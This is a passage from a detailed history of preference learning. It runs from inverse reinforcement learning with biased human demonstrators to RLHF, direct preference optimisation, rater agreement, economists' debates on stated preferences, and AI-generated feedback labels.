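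Evans and colleagues had no record of what the imaginary diner wanted, so they compared the algorithm with human judgment. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show that most people would think so. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the diner was well informed and had chosen the café before, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of walks like Alice's and Beth's. Another 71 people, who weren't given that background, more often mentioned a false belief or an ordinary preference. People infer weakness of will mostly when they already have reason to think that the person wanted something else.

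### Robots that expect caution

Roboticists were more interested in risk. From 2017 Anirudha Majumdar, Sumeet Singh, Marco Pavone and colleagues developed risk-sensitive IRL, partly with coherent risk measures, a tool from finance. A coherent risk measure considers a set of probability distributions and values a gamble by its average outcome under the most pessimistic one. If a driver thinks the chance of losing 100 rather than nothing is between 50% and 70%, the measure treats the gamble as a loss of 70. The algorithm has to infer both the driver's cost function and how pessimistic the driver is. If the set includes the true probabilities, the measure can describe caution but not recklessness.

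In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) put prospect theory's 1992 formulas for value and decision weights inside a logit rule, and compared this with a logit rule based on expected reward. In an online study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would make them late and cost a smaller fine. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on was cheaper on average. On a logarithmic measure of prediction error, where lower is better, prospect theory scored −5.7 and the ordinary logit rule −3.3, with the whole advantage coming from the cases where the chance of a red light was 5%.

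A second task involved stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people in an online study preferred the stable tower. Ten people then built towers with the robot, and they built the stable one in 75% of trials. The robot that used the ordinary logit rule predicted that people would build the unstable tower, and it kept reaching for the cup its partner wanted. People finished faster with the robot that used prospect theory, and its arm travelled a shorter distance.

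These results show that expecting caution helps a robot, but they are weak evidence for prospect theory. The ordinary logit rule can never predict that most people will choose the option with the lower average reward, so it could not account for most people choosing the stable tower. The prospect theory model has five extra parameters, and in the online study Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates would have predicted the wrong tower, because they give a 20% chance a weight of 0.26, which makes the unstable tower worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. A robot that only counted what earlier partners had built would also have reached for the right cup.

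Kwon and colleagues also gave the robot the rewards, so it only had to predict people's choices. Inferring rewards from choices is harder, because a person's caution can come from a bias or from a real dislike of losing.

### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to infer what an irrational agent wants. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker, holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, and calls because her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and calls because his confidence suggests that he has four tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

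Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Even so, every reward function fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person in new environments, which can resolve the ambiguity in ordinary IRL, does not help.

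Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by choosing the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations are then very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner is just a list of what they do.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
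- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits must reproduce the behaviour when its planner is applied to its reward. Adding a line or two to a program for the explanation therefore gives a program for the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three absurd explanations each need only a few more lines than the behaviour, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic explanation should be longer, because it also has to specify when the person errs and by how much.

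This last step is a conjecture, and "a few lines" depends on the programming language. But another part of the argument requires no assumption about how complicated people are. Reversing the sign of the reward in the true explanation, and adding an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program hardly any longer. The person now appears to want the opposite of everything they want, and a machine that maximised this reward would do as much harm as it could.

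People judge each other's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. But people do not share them completely. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

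### Learning the bias from data

The proof rules out learning without assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions would be enough. They represented the planner with a neural network and assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version was also given the person's rewards in some tasks. In another, they instead assumed that the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the person.

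The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators moving around grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, and others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type came with and without logit noise. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward a good planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards:

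| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
| Optimal with logit noise | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, rewards known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem occurs in practice. The network without a starting assumption predicted behaviour better, but it did not infer what the demonstrators wanted. For demonstrators who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started by assuming near-optimal planning.

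Learning the bias also introduced error, because the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. For demonstrators with a bias but no noise, an exact planner that ignored the bias recovered 88% to 99% of the reward, while the two successful learned planners recovered 81% to 92%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This holds only for demonstrators without noise, since with noise the exact planner recovered as little as 9%.

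### Mistakes that reveal more

An observer who knows someone's bias can learn more from that person's mistakes than from perfect behaviour. When a perfectly consistent walker goes to the café, the observer learns only that the café is better than a doughnut. Alice's lapse shows that the café is between one and a half and three times as good as the doughnut.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed more generally that biased behaviour can reveal more about the reward than perfect planning does. They wrote each bias as a change to the Bellman equation. Short-sightedness, for example, lowers the discount factor, and overconfidence distorts the probabilities of what happens next. In small random environments, every type of bias they tried except loss aversion made behaviour more informative than perfect planning at some strength. They also proved that behaviour with logit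 noise can reveal everything about the reward in cases where perfect planning reveals nothing.

The clearest example is a simulated driver stuck behind slower traffic, watched by an observer who doesn't know how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars however much they value speed. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead overtakes by leaving the road if they value speed enough, and merges otherwise. When the driver was equally likely to have any of four preferences for speed, watching the far-sighted driver reduced the observer's uncertainty about that preference by only 0.004 out of a possible 1.39, while watching the most short-sighted driver reduced it by 0.70.

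Inferring rewards from biased choices depends heavily on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues assumed logit noise for demonstrators with a different bias, the inferences could be worse than making none. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than assuming logit noise. These results look more alarming than Shah and colleagues' partly because the two groups measured different things. Chan and colleagues scored the probability assigned to the true reward, which heavily penalises confident errors. In Shah and colleagues' grids, a planner could do well just by finding the best square.

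All of these demonstrators were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that testing real people would require knowing their true rewards, and that any method of finding those out would itself rest on assumptions about bias.

### Mistakes as saved effort

Psychologists have also tried to derive biases from a single principle. In resource-rational models, which Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman described in 2015, people make good use of limited time and mental effort, and their mistakes result from thinking less to save both. This could replace a list of separate biases with one theory of how people ration their thinking.

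Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, turned the idea into an inference method with adjustable costs for several kinds of mental work. One is the cost of departing from a habit. If h(a) is the habitual probability of action a, v(a) is its value and c is the cost of departing from habit, the best compromise is

P(a) proportional to h(a) × exp(v(a)/c).

When all habits are equally strong, this is the logit rule. Suppose that habit alone would make a commuter turn left 90% of the time, that turning right is better by 1, and that c = 1. The commuter then turns right only 23% of the time. An observer using the logit rule would conclude that turning left is better by 1.2.

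The observer can correct this error only by knowing the habit. Without knowing it, the observer can also assume that the commuter turns left 77% of the time by habit and does not care which way to go. This assumption fits the choices perfectly, and it makes the commuter an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's person who wants nothing. They raise a different objection to resource rationality. They argue that resource rationality might show that many biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved, but that this would reveal people's goals only if people roughly shared evolution's goals, which they do not.

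### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human bias will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Shah and colleagues cite a 2017 warning by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans that the wrong model of a bias can lead to arbitrarily bad results. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that such results are possible but gave conditions that prevent them.

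"On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models" (2022) measures a model's error by its divergence from the person's real choice probabilities. When actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a model that is almost perfect by this measure can still lead to a very wrong reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves as the model predicts except in tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data, a bias that nobody is likely to have.

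Their positive result requires choice probabilities to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a reward grows must not become more likely again as the reward grows further. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the model's average divergence, where c measures how strongly the condition holds, so the bound tightens as the model of people improves.

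Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm had to infer the position of the pad, and its estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect pilots to something closer to how people actually flew. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was only a single number, the pad's position.

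Beth, an ordinary sophisticated discounter, violates the condition. With the nearer doughnut shop removed, her route depends on the café's value. Below 20, she takes the direct road and has a doughnut. Between 20 and 30, she takes the detour. Above 30, she takes the direct road again because she can trust herself to walk past the shop. The guarantee does not cover her because, as the café's value rises, she stops taking the direct road and then goes back to it.

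Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked a stricter question. They assumed unlimited data and worked out exactly which errors in a model would do no harm at all:

| Assumed model of the person | Harmless errors if only the best behaviour matters | Harmless errors if the ranking of all behaviours matters |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
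| Logit noise around perfect planning | Any that leave the best actions the most frequent | Wrong amount of noise |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong amount of noise |

The middle row shows why the logit rule often works for people who do not follow it. The rule can get the exact frequencies wrong and still work, as long as people usually do what is best for them. But it fails when a bias makes the worse action more common, as with the daily cigarette. Since Rust's model gives the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy, the bottom row applies to it as well.

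None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. They add that a nearly correct factor will presumably give a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues have a bound for this case, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.98 and an assumed one of 0.99, the bound on the divergence is 200. By comparison, a model that gives a 1% chance to something people do half the time has a divergence of only 1.6.

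A person's errors can also shrink with practice. In May 2026, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues studied how an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still learning a task, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They considered learners whose average shortfall from the best strategy approaches zero over time, and learners whose behaviour settles into the logit rule. They proved guarantees for some inference methods and showed that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Stuart Russell, who proposed IRL in 1998, co-wrote the paper.

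### What counts as an error

All of this work assumes that a person has a stable preference and models bias as an adjustable layer around it. Even the learner has a single reward that stays the same while the behaviour changes. Critics in economics call this picture the inner rational agent. The researcher decides what counts as preference and what counts as bias. Evans and colleagues, for example, treat the value Alice gives the café before discounting as her preference, and her choice at the shop door as a lapse.

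Economists would dispute calling some of these decisions suboptimal. Kwon and colleagues describe the stable tower that way because it earns one point less on average, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does not require anyone to maximise average points. If each extra point matters a little less to a builder than the one before, 20 points for certain can be worth more than a 20% chance of 105. The builders violated no axiom of expected utility, so prospect theory was not needed to explain their choice.

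Reward learning also adopted only part of prospect theory. Chan and colleagues' version reduces the value of large gains and magnifies losses but leaves out the decision weights. Both they and Kwon and colleagues fix the reference point at a reward of zero, whereas Kahneman and Tversky had let it depend on how the person sees the situation. With a fixed reference point, the programmer's choice of zero determines which outcomes the simulated person treats as losses. In a task that never ends, adding 5 to every reward does not change a perfect planner's choices, but it can turn every loss into a gain for a loss-averse planner.

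These models leave out the idea that people construct their preferences while answering. The reference lists of Evans, Shah, Chan, Hong and their colleagues all include work by Kahneman or Tversky, but none includes the experiments on preference reversals. Armstrong and Mindermann come closest, citing a study by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for chocolate and wine. They treat this effect as a bias whose size an observer would have to measure for each product and person. Lichtenstein and Slovic's work suggests that some buyers may instead have had no price in mind before they were asked.

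## Paid raters and language models, 2019 to 2026

The comparisons in Christiano's experiments came from contractors and the researchers themselves. From 2019, OpenAI applied the same method to language models and built a production process around it, with hired raters, written instructions and quality control. The raters now judged text, usually text that someone else had requested.

### From picking summaries to ranking answers

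Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarise news articles and posts from the forum Reddit. Raters saw four outputs and picked the best, so the reward model used Luce's rule with four options. The training reward also included a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

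r(answer) − β log(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced ungrammatical strings of happy words.

The style training worked well with 5,000 choices, and raters preferred the result to the original model's text at least 86% of the time. When trained to summarise with 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they slightly preferred the output of a program that copied the first three sentences to the model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copying because it was a quick way to make sure that a summary was accurate. The instructions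 had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) supervised their raters much more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. A third model, trained on comparisons and about five times the size of the first, did better still. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered its score by about five points, to 65%.

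Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to requests of every kind. Their pipeline became the standard one:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A program split each ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model to them with the pairwise logit loss.
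3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn more predicted reward, minus the penalty for drifting.

Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. OpenAI used the technique again for ChatGPT, which it released at the end of 2022.

Ranking produces many pairs for little work, with nine outputs yielding 36, but it cannot reveal the cycles that Tversky found because a ranking is never circular. If three answers are equally good and a rater compares each pair independently, a quarter of the results will be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, or the reverse. The pairs from a ranking are also not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through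 the data, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together. Econometricians usually treat a ranking as a series of logit choices instead, first the best of all the options, then the best of those left.

By this time the formula's origins were hard to trace. Ziegler and colleagues cite Christiano's team for the method of asking people to pick the best response, but they cite no work on the theory of choice. Stiennon and colleagues credit their reward model to research on learning to rank, the field of RankNet. A reader would have to follow the citations through another machine-learning paper to find Luce's work.

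### Removing the reward model

For any given reward, the objective in step 3 has an exact solution. The best model gives answer y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(k) × exp(r(k)/β) over all possible answers k. This is the formula that Jarrett and colleagues used for a person who pays a cost to depart from habit, with the original language model as the habit. Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because the sum includes every possible text, and so developers used reinforcement learning to approximate the solution.

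Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

P(A over B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

Training can therefore adjust the language model directly to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose the original model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and their rewards are 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the solution changes the probabilities to 53%, 29% and 18%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to original probability are 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03, which are one unit apart, like the rewards. With β = 0.5, the penalty for departing from the original model is weaker, and A's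 probability rises to 80%.

Rafailov and colleagues report that the method does as well as reinforcement learning or better, with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with making training simpler and more stable. But it keeps the Bradley–Terry model and the assumption that reward is measured in units of the raters' error size. Under that model, when each pair has only one label, the winner has won all its comparisons, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows. A perfect fit would therefore give the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the penalty. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2023 and proposed a loss with a finite target for the gap.

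### How often raters agree

All three OpenAI projects measured how often two people made the same choice:

| Task | Raters with one another | Researchers with one another | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful story continuations, best of four (Ziegler and colleagues) | 38% | 62% | 25% |
| Reddit summaries, best of four (Ziegler and colleagues) | 46% | 61% | 25% |
| Reddit summaries, pairs (Stiennon and colleagues) | 72% | 73% | 50% |
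| Answers to general prompts (Ouyang and colleagues) | 73% | Not given | 50% |

The top two rows follow the appendix of Ziegler's paper. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between raters and authors.

Agreement of 72% can come from very different data. If all pairs are equally hard, each rater picks the more popular answer 83% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1.6. But agreement would also be 72% if the choice was obvious in 44% of pairs and a coin toss in the rest. Stiennon and colleagues also found that replacing one rater's choice with the majority choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally hard, and researchers were as variable as raters, agreement would rise to 78%. If the pairs were a mixture of obvious choices and coin tosses, it would not rise at all. So in most of the disputed pairs, raters probably leaned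 towards one answer.

A majority vote would help just as much if raters firmly disagreed as if they wavered, and since most pairs had only one rater, these data cannot separate the two. (How to combine raters who really disagree is a separate problem.)

How often raters agree also limits how well a reward model can predict their choices. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, a model that always picked the answer most raters preferred would match 84% of choices if all pairs were equally hard, and 73% under the mixture. Their reward models matched 72.4% of choices by raters whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by other raters. If Ouyang's data resembled Stiennon's, the reward models could still have improved considerably.

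The level of disagreement also varied. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, and on about 95% of those they had discussed together. Discussion may have corrected oversights, or it may have created a shared standard where there had been none, as Slovic would have expected to some extent.

### What economists learned from hypothetical questions

A rater who picks one medical answer over another does not act on the advice, whereas Harold Zurcher had to run the buses whose engines he chose not to replace. Economists call choices like the rater's stated preferences, and by the time of InstructGPT they had argued for decades about how far to trust them.

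The dispute became heated after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Most Americans would never visit the damaged coast, but many cared about it, and no market price measured how much. The state of Alaska hired Richard Carson and colleagues to measure this with contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay for a public benefit. They described a programme to prevent another such spill and asked roughly a thousand people whether they would vote for it if it cost them a given amount in tax. The median household was willing to pay about $31, which came to $2.8 billion for the country.

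Exxon funded research by critics of the method, including Hausman, who had helped develop the test of IIA. In one study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Hausman and Peter Diamond argued that people who gave such answers were expressing approval of a good cause rather than a preference with a price. Defenders such as Michael Hanemann blamed badly designed surveys.

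The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was responsible for US rules on assessing oil damage, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. The panel concluded in 1993 that it could give courts a reasonable starting point, but only under demanding conditions. Interviewers should question people, preferably in person, describe the programme accurately, remind them of their budgets and of alternatives, and put the question as a vote on a tax. They should also let people decline to answer and ask for their reasons. The results should show that people would pay more for a larger benefit.

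Economists had also measured hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. In a 2001 review, John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated what they would pay about threefold on average. In a 2005 review, James Murphy and colleagues found a median overstatement of 35%.

One remedy is to make honesty the respondent's best strategy, which economists call incentive compatibility. In a procedure that Marschak published with Gordon Becker and Morris DeGroot in 1964, the owner of an item names a selling price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the owner sells at the offer. An owner who values the item at $5 but asks for $7 misses a good sale if the offer is $6, and one who asks for $3 may have to sell for $4.

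### Which safeguards raters have

A bias that inflates every stated value equally would do no harm in a paired comparison, because it would cancel. But raters don't use the answers they compare, and some qualities matter only to the person who does. A rater has to spend time looking for a false statement that a user would discover when the advice failed. The copied summaries are an example of what can happen when raters don't spend that time.

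The OpenAI projects had counterparts to some of the economists' safeguards:

| Safeguard in valuation surveys | Counterpart in the OpenAI projects |
|---|---|
| The respondent bears the consequences of the answer | None described |
| Pilot testing of the questions | Stiennon and colleagues did many comparisons themselves and tried out the task on a few raters |
| A way to decline to answer | Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip very unclear prompts |
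| Questions about reasons | Stiennon and colleagues gave raters space to explain a decision |
| A test of whether answers reflect the size of the benefit | None described |

In economists' terms, the projects' incentives were compatible with raters reporting somebody else's preferences rather than their own. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, not by the comparison, so raters gained nothing directly by rushing. However, the researchers kept only raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and dismissed the worst performers. For Ziegler and colleagues, the labelling company Scale AI mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and filtered out freelancers who did badly on them. In both systems, a rater who wanted to keep the job had reason to predict what the researchers or the trusted raters would choose.

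This was partly deliberate. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, and hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In borderline cases during evaluation, raters were to consider which output they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. These choices combine the rater's taste, a guess about what the user wanted, and the company's rules. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the result as alignment to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves.

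Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of raters without a screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters, so screening did not make raters unusually uniform.

### Scores against comparisons

In an early version of Ziegler and colleagues' project, raters scored outputs from 1 to 10. Two good raters often ranked outputs alike but used the scale differently, as one would expect from the ordinal theory of utility. Some scores bunched at 7 and 8, so a careless rater could pass the quality checks by giving only those scores. Scores also drifted as the model improved and raters adjusted to better text.

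Comparisons avoid these problems but record less information. Stiennon and colleagues' raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss used only which option they preferred. This is still the usual practice, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on training language models. An early interface at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allows ties. In both cases, developers usually reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training.

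In 2023, Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover tested whether scores and comparisons lead to the same conclusions. They collected both for the same answers, from people and from a language model, and found that the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time. If there were only two possible verdicts, random ones would disagree half the time, so the 60% must include many cases where one format gave a tie. This makes the disagreement less dramatic than the reversals between choosing and pricing gambles. But the format also changed which system looked best. Models trained on comparisons beat their rivals when the evaluation used comparisons, but not when it used scores.

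In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo asked crowdworkers to score text overall and report specific errors, and varied how assertive the text was. The overall scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes, and crowdworkers noticed fewer of them in assertive text. More careful comparisons would not fix this, because raters who agree with one another can all miss the same error.

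Reward models can exaggerate such tendencies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed in a single feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. The models favoured the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and their choices differed from people's preferences in about 40%.

### A list of assumptions

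In their 2023 history of RLHF, Lambert and colleagues trace reward models back through control theory and economics to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which held that a decision should weigh outcomes by their probability. They discuss von Neumann and Morgenstern, Arrow and the economist Amartya Sen. They do not mention Marschak or McFadden, although the reward model is a case of the theory those two developed. They also observe that work on RLHF seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which they attribute to RLHF having developed through engineering.

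Lambert and colleagues identify four assumptions that came with the older theories:

- Human preferences and goals exist.
- All of them can be measured as quantities.
- A higher reward means better behaviour.
- Problems of maximising reward have optimal solutions.

They add six "presumptions", which practitioners rely on without a theoretical basis:

- Finite data are enough to find optimal solutions in complex environments.
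- Changes in people's preferences over time and between contexts do not undermine the reward.
- Pairwise preferences are an adequate basis for human values.
- One model can represent many people by combining their preferences.
- The only preferences in the finished model come from the comparison data.
- Training draws on all the preferences in the data uniformly.

The paper presents these as research questions and does not test them, but results from the OpenAI projects bear on two of them. The first is the presumption about changing preferences. Lambert's lecture lists drift during labelling as one reason von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions fail. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this drift by including comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Raters chose each kind at a roughly constant rate throughout the project. Because scores did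 drift in Ziegler's project, this suggests that raters' standards for a good score change more easily than their choices between two texts. The evidence is limited, since opposite changes in different raters could have cancelled out, and regular feedback from the researchers may have kept the raters consistent.

The finished model always combines the raters' choices with the original model's tendencies, and β determines the mixture. In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, answer C is the worst but keeps a probability of 18%, because the original model gave it 50%. If the original model had given all three answers equal probability, C would have ended up at 9%.

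In *The Nature of Preferences*, a later chapter on the same history, Lambert notes that practitioners mostly try to improve performance on particular skills and do not check the result against particular values. Companies seldom publish their instructions to raters, so outsiders can rarely compare what the raters were told with how the model behaves.

### When a model supplies the labels

By 2026, human comparisons were one input among several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a human comparison costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than one cent. A small contract for human data costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers often discard much of the early work.

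Language models now write most example answers of the kind that people wrote for InstructGPT. Academic studies find that comparisons labeled by models work about as well as those labeled by people, but leading companies still buy human comparisons and regard them as a competitive advantage. Some studies get the best results by sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and model labels the reverse. Human labels are low in bias only relative to model labels, given what Hosking and colleagues found.

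Large-scale use of model-generated labels began with Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a language model receives a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and chooses the answer that better fits the principle. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) narrows the task by instructing the model to judge the answers on one principle at a time and ignore their other qualities.

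The Bradley–Terry formula also works on labels from a language model, but its noise term no longer represents anything Thurstone or McFadden had in mind. In early versions of the method, developers compared the probabilities that the judging model gave to the letters A and B. If A gets 73%, the log odds are about 1, and so is the reward gap. A program can now read Georgescu-Roegen's choice probability, p(x, y), after one question, whereas an economist could estimate it only by repeating a choice many times.

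That number, however, depends on temperature, a software setting that divides a language model's log odds before the model picks a word. Halving the temperature raises A's chance from 73% to 88%. If developers then fit a reward model to sampled labels, the reward gap between A and B doubles from 1 to 2, even though the judge model and the answers are unchanged. With human raters, the unit of reward at least reflected how hard people found the choice.

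Repeated labels also help less when they come from one model. A majority vote among three human raters improved agreement in Stiennon's data because the raters made partly different mistakes. Labels from one model share its biases, including a tendency to prefer its own writing, so a vote removes only the variation between samples.

Other training in 2026 does not use choices. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, so the developer sets the reward directly, as in chess. For questions whose answers can't be checked this way, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies to each response. One published prompt for science questions calls for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. The weighted total has the same form as the utility that McFadden gave to a freeway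 route. McFadden estimated his weights from the highway department's decisions, whereas a language model makes up the rubric's weights when it writes the criteria.

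## Choices that depend on the options shown, 2018 to 2026

The logit rule's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) matters when a rater picks the best of several answers instead of scoring each one by itself with a rubric. Economists had known since 1960 that the assumption fails when options are near copies, such as a red bus and a blue bus. Roboticists ran into the same problem because almost every option available to a robot has near copies.

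### Many paths to the same place

Someone guiding a robot arm across a table can choose among countless paths, most of which differ from their neighbours by millimetres. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with an obstacle between start and goal. If one path passes on the left and an equally good one passes on the right, the logit rule gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding two more paths on the right, almost identical to the first, cuts the left path's probability to 1/4.

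Their correction divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

P(path) proportional to exp(R(path)) / (sum of s(path, k) over all paths k, including itself)

where R is the reward and s(path, k) = exp(−d²/(2σ²)). Here d is the distance between two paths' features, such as their length or how close they come to the obstacle, and σ sets how close two paths must be to count as similar. If the three right-hand paths have identical features and the left one resembles none of them, each right-hand path's weight is divided by 3, and the left path keeps its 1/2. If the right-hand paths have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, the left path gets 46%. The choice of σ matters, because the formula turns back into the logit rule both when no two paths count as similar and when all of them do.

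This repair reached robotics when Bobu and colleagues adapted a rule by the economist Faruk Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. They also cite Moshe Ben-Akiva's 1973 work on travel demand.

In an online test of the correction, people chose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw one good route on the left and three on the right. The logit rule predicted that 23% of them would go left, and the corrected rule predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did, which differs significantly from the logit prediction but not from the corrected one. With so few people, however, the result is compatible with any true share between about 26% and 57%. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither rule predicted.

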